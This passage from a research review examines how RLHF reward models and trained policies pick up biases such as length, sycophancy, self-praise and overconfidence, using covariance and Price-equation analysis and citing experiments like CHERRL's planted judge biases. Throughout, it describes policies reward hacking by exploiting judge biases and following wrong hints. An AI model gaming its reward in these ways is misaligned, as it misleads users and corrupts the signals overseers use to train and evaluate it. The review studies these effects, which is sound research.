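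Agreement with the user was harder to remove. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on MMLU, the correction cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions the model had got wrong, it also cut how often a correct suggestion helped, from 82.6% to 37.2%. On mathematics, the correction increased agreement with wrong suggestions. Fein and colleagues class this sycophancy as "high-complexity", along with a weak tendency to reward the writing style of particular language models.

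This sorting comes close to a measure of simplicity, but it is partly circular because it defines a bias as simple partly by whether the correction works. A second test partly avoids this problem. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect each feature in the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a new classifier on what remained. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the classifier's score (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.996 to 0.509. The classifiers could not cleanly separate harmful from helpful agreement even before any removal, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77.

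All of these measurements come from fully trained reward models. A developer could run the classifier on the pretrained checkpoint instead, but nobody has shown that the resulting ranking would match the order in which biases appear. A reward model can also acquire a bias that is complex by this standard. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, harmful agreement was common even though no single direction accounted for it.

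### Bias from the annotators and bias from the network

A developer who wants to use learning order needs to know whether a reward model's bias comes from the preference data or from how the network learns it. If annotators prefer lists, a reward model that favours lists has learned its task. Zhang and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4 preferred longer answers, bold text and lists, with GPT-4 usually showing the stronger preference. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links, so a reward model could learn that preference from AI labels without simplicity bias.

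The data also affects what policies learn. *DCRM* (2025) trained policies directly on preference pairs and found that they generally learned features in proportion to how often those features distinguished the preferred answers. This is consistent with frequency in the data determining what a model learns, and it leaves less for simplicity to explain.

A reward model can also appear to exaggerate annotators' preferences when it has learned them accurately. If annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, a perfectly calibrated reward model scores the longer one higher in every such pair. FsfairX's training data contained exclamation marks in 15.4% of preferred answers and 15.9% of rejected ones, yet the model preferred the version with exclamation marks in only 28.5% of Zhang and colleagues' controlled comparisons. A slight penalty for exclamation marks would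 be enough to produce that result. To detect a bias the model added, researchers would have to compare its predicted probabilities with how often annotators make the same choice.

Some biases seem to come from outside the preference labels. After Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text, their reward model still favoured bold text in 57.5% of pairs, though this is weak evidence because there were only 200 pairs. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list, even though developers rarely train them on multiple-choice questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Christian and colleagues on biases that reward models inherit from their pretrained base models. A reward model could have such a bias before it trains on any preference pairs.

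Some of the reward for length may also be justified. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, more slowly up to about 200, and with no clear trend after that. Extra words in a very short answer often add information, which could explain this pattern, but a crude length bias that levels off could produce the same curve.

### When each bias appears

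Few studies seem to have tracked these biases during reward model training. The most direct evidence comes from *WorldPM* (2025), which studies how preference models change with scale. It compares how strongly style correlates with human choices and with the models' predictions. The models relied too heavily on style at first, but less so as they saw more data. According to the paper, they quickly learned the pairs in which the better-styled answer won and spent most of training on the minority in which it lost.

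This is the pattern in the worked example, where the reward model first picks the longer answer every time and only later learns to choose some shorter ones. The result is good evidence for the ordering claim in reward models. But the pairs a model fits first are also more common, so the result is equally consistent with networks learning frequent patterns first. A decline in reliance on style also doesn't show when the model began to recognise quality.

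The WorldPM models' predictions remained more strongly correlated with style than human choices were. Some difference is expected, since human choices contain noise that a model's predictions don't. But in the worked example, the finished reward model picks the longer answer in only 55% of pairs, less often than the annotators do, because it has learned to follow correctness. By that comparison, the WorldPM models had probably not learned enough about quality to stop relying on style.

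Model size has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues reproduce RM-Bench scores for four reward models in the Skywork-V2 series, built on Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. All four scored between 90% and 93% when style favoured the correct answer, so even the smallest could use style. When style favoured the wrong answer, accuracy rose with size from 54.8% to 70.1%. Because this comparison is between finished models, it doesn't show whether a model picks up style before quality within a single training run.

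Singhal and colleagues tracked individual preference pairs over several epochs (passes through the data). In most of the pairs where the reward model was most confident, the longer answer had won, and in most of its most confident mistakes, it had favored the longer answer. But to reduce noise, they excluded the first epoch, where the order of learning would show up. Many reward models, including those of Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, are trained for only one epoch.

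The measurements described here of how reward models respond to confidence and agreement were all taken after training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) audits sycophancy at successive training stages of OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, two open model families, but these are language models, not reward models. A comparable study of reward models would save checkpoints throughout the first epoch and test each one for padding, hedging, agreement, and correctness with style held equal. If reward models learn simple features first, accuracy on pairs where style favours the wrong answer should fall below its starting level before it rises, and the fall should come while accuracy on pairs matched for style is still close to chance.

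## What decides how fast a policy takes up a rewarded habit?

A reward model that scores long, confident answers highly can change the policy only if the policy writes some answers that are longer or more confident than others. Training then shifts probability towards those answers, at a speed that depends on how much the policy's answers vary and how closely the variation follows the reward. The mathematics of this shift has no term for how simple a feature is.

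### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a policy's possible answers as a population under selection. Let $s(x,y)$ measure some trait of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, such as its length, and let $T_t$ be the trait's average under the policy $\pi_t$ at step $t$. One update multiplies the probability of each answer by

$$\omega_t(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

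The average of $\omega_t$ under the old policy is 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update. The new average of the trait is the old policy's average of $\omega_t s$, so the change is

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s] = \text{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s)$$

For example, suppose ten answers are equally likely and four of them are long. An update raises the probability of each long answer by 15% and lowers that of each short one by 10%. The share of long answers rises from 40% to 46%, and the covariance is 0.06.

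George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change. His full version has a second term, $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$, for cases where an individual's trait changes between generations. This term is zero for traits of the output, such as length, because the same answer has the same length whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can matter for internal traits, because training may change the activations a network produces on the same text.

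The equation holds for any update, whatever caused it. To bring in the reward, consider an idealised update that multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities for each prompt. In that case $\omega_t \approx 1 + \eta(r - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward for the prompt, and

$$\Delta T_t \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}_t(r, s)$$

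This covariance compares answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does. If a policy writes longer answers to harder questions, but always the same length for a given question, such an update has no differences in length to reinforce. Singhal and colleagues' correlation between length and reward on WebGPT is also measured within prompts.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty leads to the same covariance. For a single prompt, the policy should maximise

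$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$, which is $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)) - \beta$, must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

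with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the starting policy tilted towards high reward. For small tilts, the average of any feature $f$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f] + \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(f, r)}{\beta}$$

After $t$ idealised updates, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{\eta t r}$. This is the same tilt with $\eta t$ in place of $1/\beta$, so in this model stopping early has the same effect as penalising drift heavily.

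Recent training runs use KL penalties so small that the optimum alone barely helps predict which habit comes first. *DeepSeek-R1* uses a $\beta$ of 0.001, at which a reward difference of 1 would multiply a habit's odds by $e^{1000}$ at the optimum. Any consistently rewarded habit would therefore end up in practically every answer, and the order in which habits appear depends on the path training takes to get there.

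### Length against correctness

Suppose that, among the assistant's answers to the question about bread, reward has a correlation of 0.5 with length and 0.2 with correctness. A feature's correlation with reward is their covariance divided by both standard deviations. By the formula above, each feature's average therefore shifts by its correlation times $\sigma_r/\beta$, in units of the feature's standard deviation, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If $\beta$ is five times $\sigma_r$, length rises by 0.1 standard deviations and correctness by 0.04. If length has a standard deviation of 100 words and accuracy starts at 60%, the average answer gets 10 words longer and accuracy rises by 2 percentage points.

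In this calculation, a complicated feature with the same correlation would move just as far as length, which is a simple one. Simplicity can affect the result only through the correlation, which depends on how often and how variably the starting policy produces the feature.

If each extra word adds a fixed amount to the reward and length is unrelated to anything else the reward model scores, the covariance is proportional to the variance of length. Halving the spread of answer lengths then cuts the shift to a quarter. For a habit that an answer either has or lacks, with a starting rate of $p$, the covariance is

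$$p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}})$$

A habit that appears in half of all answers and adds 0.1 to the reward initially grows about 25 times as fast as one that appears in one answer in a thousand and adds 1.

Starting rates can even reverse the order in which a policy takes up length and correctness. The table treats both as yes-or-no features that vary independently. A long answer gets 1 more reward than a short one, and a correct answer gets 0.4 more than a wrong one. If both features start at 50% and the reward's standard deviation is 1, these reward differences give the correlations of 0.5 and 0.2. The middle column keeps the same reward difference for length, but only 1% of answers are long at the start.

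| $\eta t$ | Long answers, starting at 50% | Long answers, starting at 1% | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 3% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% | 88% |
| 8 | 100% | 97% | 96% |

If long answers are common at the start, length stays ahead of accuracy throughout, but if they are rare, accuracy improves first and length increases rapidly after most answers are already correct. The feature and the reward for it are the same in both cases, but the rarity of long answers lowers the initial correlation between length and reward from 0.5 to about 0.11.

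This could explain the order in which fine-tuning exploits features without appealing to simplicity bias. Answers sampled from a pretrained model nearly always differ in length, which gives training some variance to act on. On a hard question, though, every sampled answer may be wrong. Correctness then has no covariance with the reward, so training can't increase it, however large the reward for a correct answer.

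### Rare habits start even more slowly

The idealised update changes the log-probability of every answer in proportion to its reward, even answers the policy rarely produces, but ordinary training can reinforce only the answers it samples. In a policy that stores a separate number for each answer, the average GRPO update to that number is proportional to the answer's advantage times its current probability.

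The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the company Reflection describes its open-weight language model, turns this into a forecasting rule. Suppose a habit appears in a fraction $p$ of answers and scores $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives within a group. Its average advantage is $(1-p)g$, while that of the other answers is $-pg$. Multiplying each by its share of the answers gives $p(1-p)g$ and $-p(1-p)g$. The log-odds $L$ of the habit grow with the difference between them:

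$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,p(1-p)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. With the idealised update, the log-odds would grow at a steady rate. The extra factor $p(1-p)$ makes a large difference to rare habits. Under the idealised update, a habit that starts at 0.1% takes about three times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts at 10%. Under Reflection's rule it takes about 76 times as long. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, lists such "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the effects of the starting policy.

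Reflection measured $p$ and $g$ from a few dozen scored groups before training and fitted $\kappa\eta$ on one completed run. A companion equation, in which reward rises in proportion to its spread within groups, predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the usual predictor, the score the starting policy could reach by keeping the best of several attempts. The rule for habits also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would become more or less common under different rewards. Reflection used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes to reduce template-heavy answers and unnecessary Markdown.

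These forecasts use no measure of complexity, so a simplicity measure would have to improve on them. There may be room for improvement, since a correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. The 318 runs also tested how much reward rose, not which of several exploits came first. A few dozen groups may miss a rare exploit. Forty groups of eight answers would include a habit found in one answer per thousand only about 27% of the time.

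Beam's training also shows how much the starting rate of a desirable habit matters. Reflection wanted the model to decline questions it couldn't answer, but the initial policy rarely declined anything, so reinforcement learning had little to reinforce. Before reinforcement learning, the company therefore fine-tuned the model on examples in which two thirds of the answers were refusals to guess. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a related pattern in reasoning, where reinforcement learning can direct different problems to different strategies already present in the pretraining data, and selecting a strategy sometimes matters more than improving one.

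A second episode is harder to explain by starting rates. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its conversational fine-tuning examples to be more concise and less templated. The new checkpoint scored the same as the old one before reinforcement learning, but its scores rose much faster during training with the same recipe. The rewriting may have increased the spread of rewards within groups, which is part of the equation. It may also have made better answers easier for the network to learn, an effect the equation leaves out.

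### Where simplicity could still matter

A language model's answers share parameters, so reinforcing one long answer about bread can also lengthen answers to questions outside the batch. If the model can learn to write more through one constant shift, but needs a different change for almost every question to answer correctly, length and correctness could spread at very different speeds even with the same initial covariance.

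The Price equation includes this spread, because $\omega_t$ is the actual change in each answer's probability. The formula $\text{Cov}(f,r)/\beta$ leaves it out, as does a forecasting rule that uses the same learning constant for every habit. Any direct effect of simplicity on speed would have to act through this spread. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges, uses "learnability" for a related idea, that training may favour some motivations because the reward they earn can improve more quickly.

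### Traits that grow without being rewarded

Because the Price equation concerns only covariance, a trait can spread even if the reward never depends on it. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to the long-tailed widowbird, whose females prefer males with longer tails, although the extra length doesn't seem to help a male hold his territory.

They first tested the idea on a policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning reward, plus a yes-or-no trait that had no effect on reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how closely it correlated with quality, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative. The sum of the covariances overlapped the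 observed curve, but this mainly checks the calculation, since the equation is true by definition.

The next experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In a typical prompt, the model read that "another person suggested D" and had to calculate (36 + 22) × 6, replying with only a letter. The reward depended only on whether the letter was correct. The researchers varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90%, and added a control without hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

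To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues paired each of 512 questions with two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested something else. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained on hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time ended up with a difference near zero, as did the control.

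Expected reward explains this pattern. Following a hint earns reward as often as the hint is right, and ignoring it earns reward as often as the model's own answer is right. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right 50% of the time is useful to a very small model that has to multiply without showing any working. By the end of training, the model relied almost completely on the 50% hint.

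GRPO could keep the model relying on the hint. Once all eight responses to a question repeat the hinted letter, every advantage is zero, so the model gets no training signal to learn arithmetic from that question, even when the hint is wrong. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the gradient disappears because the answers no longer vary.

Following the hint isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because the reward measured exactly what the researchers wanted. The experiment shows that fixing the reward model's biases would not be enough to stop a policy from taking up an easy-to-use correlate. It also provides little evidence about simplicity, because the hint was just as simple to use in the 10% and 25% conditions, where the model did not adopt it.

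The covariance estimates differed from the measured changes in sycophancy by less than 0.033 at the end of training. But each estimate required the policy from both before and after the update. Soubki and colleagues say the method accounts for past changes, and that forecasting would need an additional model of how the policy and its traits evolve together.

Their third experiment comes closer to a forecast. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from its activations. They chose five features whose correlation with reward before training was strongly positive, five whose correlation was strongly negative and five whose correlation was near zero. To keep the second term of the Price equation at zero, they measured the features at layer 12 and trained only later layers. Features with a positive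 initial correlation generally grew, those with a negative one generally shrank, and the near-zero controls changed little.

The features levelled off after about three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. This fits the ordering claim, in which correlates change early and competence rises for longer. But nobody identified what the features represent, so they may be parts of good mathematical reasoning rather than proxies for it. The size and timing of the changes also varied between features with similar initial correlations.

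A covariance with $\omega_t$ combines the effects of everything that changed the policy, including the reward and any spillover through shared parameters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for describing the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper reports verifying the method across several training pipelines and models. Its goal is to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

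### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once and nobody can observe the true quality of an answer, so it is hard to say when a policy began to exploit a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems by planting the bias themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the score of an ordinary judge:

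$$r = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the judge's score against a list of criteria, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. Because CHERRL records the two parts separately, researchers can see when the bonus starts to drive the reward. The clean score is an imperfect measure of quality, since it comes from a language model that has its own biases.

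Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Each run used one dataset and one of four planted biases, which favoured particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed structure of three explicit parts. The lexical bias led the policy to fill its answers with "empower" on one dataset and to close them with "feel free" on the other. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking.

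They defined onset as the point when the average bonus exceeded a threshold and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset. The table also gives the range across all 12.

| Planted bias | Dataset | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Success when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 98.7% |
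| Lexical | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Lexical | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 100% |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 66% |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 95% |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 95% |
| Tone | VerInstruct | none | | | 98.7% |
| Format | HealthBench | none | | | 66% |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers told Qwen3-4B to produce each feature and counted how often it did so in 300 attempts. This test gave one value per bias, so the table repeats that value for both datasets.

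### What delayed the discovery

Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany good answers. Across the six hacking runs, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the onset of hacking is −0.83. Within each dataset, hacking always began sooner for biases with higher odds ratios. The pattern is imperfect when the datasets are pooled, because the lexical bias on VerInstruct had the highest odds ratio but was the third to be discovered.

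The covariance formula gives a reason for this result. The covariance of the planted feature with the reward has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(b,r) = \text{Cov}(b, J_{\text{clean}}) + 0.5\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that have the feature. If the feature accompanies worse answers, the first part is negative and offsets some of the bonus. Self-praise, with an odds ratio near 0.5, would therefore spread more slowly than a harmless closing phrase.

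But the effect looks too small to explain the whole delay. Suppose the clean score is either 0 or 1 and half of the answers without self-praise succeed. At the HealthBench odds ratio of 0.57, about 36% of those with self-praise would succeed, which reduces the habit's net advantage from 0.5 to about 0.36. The tone bias on the same dataset would have a net advantage of about 0.51, or 1.4 times as much, yet the policy discovered it in less than a sixth of the time. Differences in starting rates could plausibly account for most of the remaining delay. Under Reflection's rule, a habit that starts five times as rare takes roughly five times as long to become common.

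The two runs without hacking support this interpretation. Tone was the first bias the policy exploited on HealthBench, but the policy never exploited it on VerInstruct. A blessing phrase is equally complex in both datasets, and Qwen3-4B could write one almost every time it was asked. Wang and colleagues suggest that such phrases are rare in answers to VerInstruct prompts, so the policy might have needed many more steps to find the bias. A doctor's advice might well end with good wishes, but an answer that has to satisfy a list of formatting constraints seldom would. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but ranking biases by simplicity alone could not have predicted both outcomes.

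The odds ratio isn't quite a forecast either, because it uses answers from the first 60 steps of training, and the onset for tone on HealthBench came only eight steps later. A measurement on the starting policy would be a fairer test, and it could include the starting rate, as exposure does.

### What slowed the growth

How often a policy produces a feature on request seems a reasonable measure of how easy that feature is for it. By this measure, self-praise (95%) was much easier than the format (66%). But on VerInstruct, the policy began to exploit the format at step 301 and self-praise only at step 478. The format came first under every combination of thresholds, though the gap could be smaller, because the strictest thresholds put the format's onset at step 443.

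Ease of production was more informative about how quickly a feature's rate rose after discovery. In five of the six runs, the rate of the planted feature rose by at least 40% over the hundred steps after onset. The exception was the format, which Wang and colleagues infer was too rigid for the model to produce reliably at first, so the model had to learn it during training.

The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the highest-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. If reward alone set the pace, a larger bonus should have sped up this growth, at least until GRPO's normalisation cancelled the difference. So the limit was probably what the network could learn to write. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a feature's complexity can directly slow a policy's uptake of it, apart from how common the feature is at the start. A larger bonus did make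 onsets earlier, but features with lower odds ratios still came later.

The habits that appeared latest also did the most damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model trained on VerInstruct without a planted bias scored 33.3. The lexical and format biases each lowered this to 27.3, and self-praise lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the clean model scored 47.4, compared with 44.4 for the model with a lexical bias, 43.2 for the one with a tone bias, and 36.1 for the one with self-praise. The untrained model scored 42.8. This pattern fits the odds ratios, since a habit that tends to accompany failure must overcome the clean reward before it can spread.

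### Six runs on one model

The distinction between discovery and growth rests on very little data. Success on request also correlates with onset (rank correlation about −0.62), so the two measures differ less than a verbal summary suggests. The evidence for separating them comes mainly from comparing self-praise with the format, and only one format run led to hacking. Wang and colleagues used a single 4-billion-parameter model, and each onset comes from one training run. A different random seed could shift an onset that depends on when the policy happens to sample a rare feature.

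Their test of production also doesn't measure how often a model shows a habit unprompted, which is the rate reinforcement learning starts from. A model can be highly skilled at a habit but have a propensity close to zero, as when it writes self-praise whenever it is told to but almost never unprompted.

Each run had one planted bias, so its onset shows how long the policy took to find that bias without competition from other planted bonuses. When a reward model favours several features, a habit that spreads early can change how often the others appear and how much of the reward's variation they explain. Longer answers, for example, leave more room for both praise and hedging. The separate onsets in CHERRL therefore do not show which habit would spread first if the judge rewarded all four together.

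## Do length, tone and confidence rise before competence in RLHF runs?

Ordinary reward models, unlike CHERRL's judge, have several biases at once. Researchers have studied the preference for length most closely, mostly by comparing a policy before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues used. That comparison shows how much each feature changed, but not which one changed first.

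### Longer answers or better ones

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm before GRPO. They used three datasets: WebGPT, technical questions from Stack Exchange ("Stack"), and RLCD, a set of synthetic conversations. To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, they grouped answers from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide. Answers in the same bin have nearly the same length, so a rise in reward within a bin must come from something else. The fourth column below gives the share of the total reward gain that remained within bins.

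| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. Stack was the exception, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit.

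The win rates come from simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, that compared each trained policy's answers with those of its starting point. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that only measured how close an answer came to a target length. This worked about as well as the learned reward. A bias toward long answers in the simulated annotators may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. The longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than the length-only policy's (141 tokens against 118). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from using repetitive filler, so it reached the target length by being more descriptive.

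They also tried four changes to the reinforcement learning step: a stronger KL penalty, a penalty on length, leaving out very long answers, and rescaling the reward. On WebGPT, rescaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, but annotators chose the shorter answer over standard PPO's 49% of the time, so the extra hundred tokens made almost no difference to their preferences. However, every change lowered the final reward, and with the length penalty the reward did not rise at all on WebGPT and Stack.

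The best result came from changing the preference data. On Stack, balancing the pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. But the resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. So the same kind of network could improve while its answers got shorter. Balancing worked less well elsewhere. It left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance, and the RLCD policy won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO.

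The reliance on length may start in the reward models' training. For most pairs, the difference between the two scores stayed near zero over the epochs that Singhal and colleagues tracked, so a few easy pairs in which the preferred response was longer may have had most of the influence. Training on just the less confident half of the pairs lowered the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT only from 0.72 to 0.67, and it reduced accuracy on all three datasets.

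All of these policy results compare only the start and end of training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) also tracks length during training, in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. When the model was trained with GRPO, length grew throughout the run, and the average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, went from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a modified reward, the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 and answers ended up only seven tokens longer, a much better balance of score and length than any of Singhal and colleagues' changes to PPO achieved. Length still rose early in that run, then fell back once performance had stabilised. But the score was improving while length rose, so this is weak evidence that length came first.

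### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of training against a reward model for too long. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

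The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The slope is $a - b - b\log d$, which puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$.

KL divergence increased steadily during training, so the curve also shows that improvement came first and damage later. This is weak evidence against the ordering claim, because neither score separates length from the rest of an answer. The gold model had learned from human preferences and may reward length, so some of the early improvement may have been padding. The formula is also least reliable early in training, the period that matters most for the ordering claim. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near that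 point.

In a simple model, the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise. Optimising the proxy then raises both parts in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score, throughout training. In this model, neither competence nor correlates such as length rise first. The model is incomplete, though, because it predicts that the true score never falls, and in practice it can.

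*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the phase in which the true score falls as the proxy score rises. A WebGPT policy that gets 98% of its reward gain from length wouldn't count as overoptimized if people preferred its answers to the earlier ones. Overoptimization curves can therefore fail to show the early phase in which a policy starts relying on a harmless correlate.

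### Do smaller models lean more on length?

If policies exploit length because it is simple, we might expect smaller policies to rely on it more. Gao and colleagues found little sign of a size effect. Their policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, did find one. They studied methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its starting probability serves as an implicit reward. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint,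 and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

Rafailov and colleagues measured reliance on length by fitting a straight line that predicted the implicit reward from the number of tokens. Length explained much more of the variation in reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger models, and it explained more at every model size when the KL budget was tight. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget extrapolates from simpler features.

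This is about the most direct evidence for a simplicity effect in preference training, but part of the correlation may be arithmetic. The line was fitted to answers that the trained model wrote itself. An answer's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, and for a model's own answers each token adds a positive amount on average. Longer answers would therefore tend to have larger log ratios even if training had taught the model nothing about length. If tokens behave roughly independently, this effect grows as the model moves away from its starting point, so it could explain some of the result for the smallest model, which moved furthest. But it predicts a weaker correlation under a tight budget, and the correlation there was stronger, so the tight-budget result is the more convincing of the two.

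That result is also relevant to the order in which features are exploited, since a tight KL budget resembles stopping early. In a related experiment, Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length, and the corrected model did worse than the standard one at small KL divergences. This suggests that length may have been the easiest improvement available. The correction did not prevent over-optimisation at larger divergences, so length was not the only feature these models exploited.

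The two findings on model size are compatible. Gao and colleagues varied the size of a policy trained against a separate reward model, and gold scores did improve when they enlarged the reward model instead. In DPO, one network both learns the preferences and writes the answers. Capacity seems to matter in the network that learns what people prefer, which agrees with Singhal and colleagues' view that the reward model causes most of the problem.

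Rafailov et al. also saved four checkpoints during the single pass through the data, and found that under loose constraints most models reached their best win rate at the first checkpoint, 25% of the way through, and then declined. They cite work by Park et al. in which DPO models kept writing longer answers throughout training, even after their win rate stopped improving. It is harder to tell whether length also started rising before win rate did, because Rafailov et al.'s first checkpoint comes too late to show it.

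### Confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before RLHF and clustered at the top of the scale after PPO or DPO. This compares only the start and end of training, and accuracy generally improved over the same PPO runs, so either confidence or accuracy could have risen first.

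In Leng and colleagues' main experiments, the standard PPO policy became less well calibrated even though none of its training prompts asked for a confidence rating. The policy therefore cannot have learned to give high ratings by being rewarded for them. More likely, a general shift towards assertive answers carried over to the ratings. When they instead trained the reward model to prefer high confidence only on good answers, and added prompts asking for ratings, calibration improved without loss of accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank by 6.4 percentage points.

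*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics and rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 67%, while average stated confidence rose from 95% to 99%. The model was still overconfident at the end, but the gap between confidence and accuracy had shrunk from 70 percentage points to 32. Because confidence started so close to 100%, it could hardly have risen before competence in this run.

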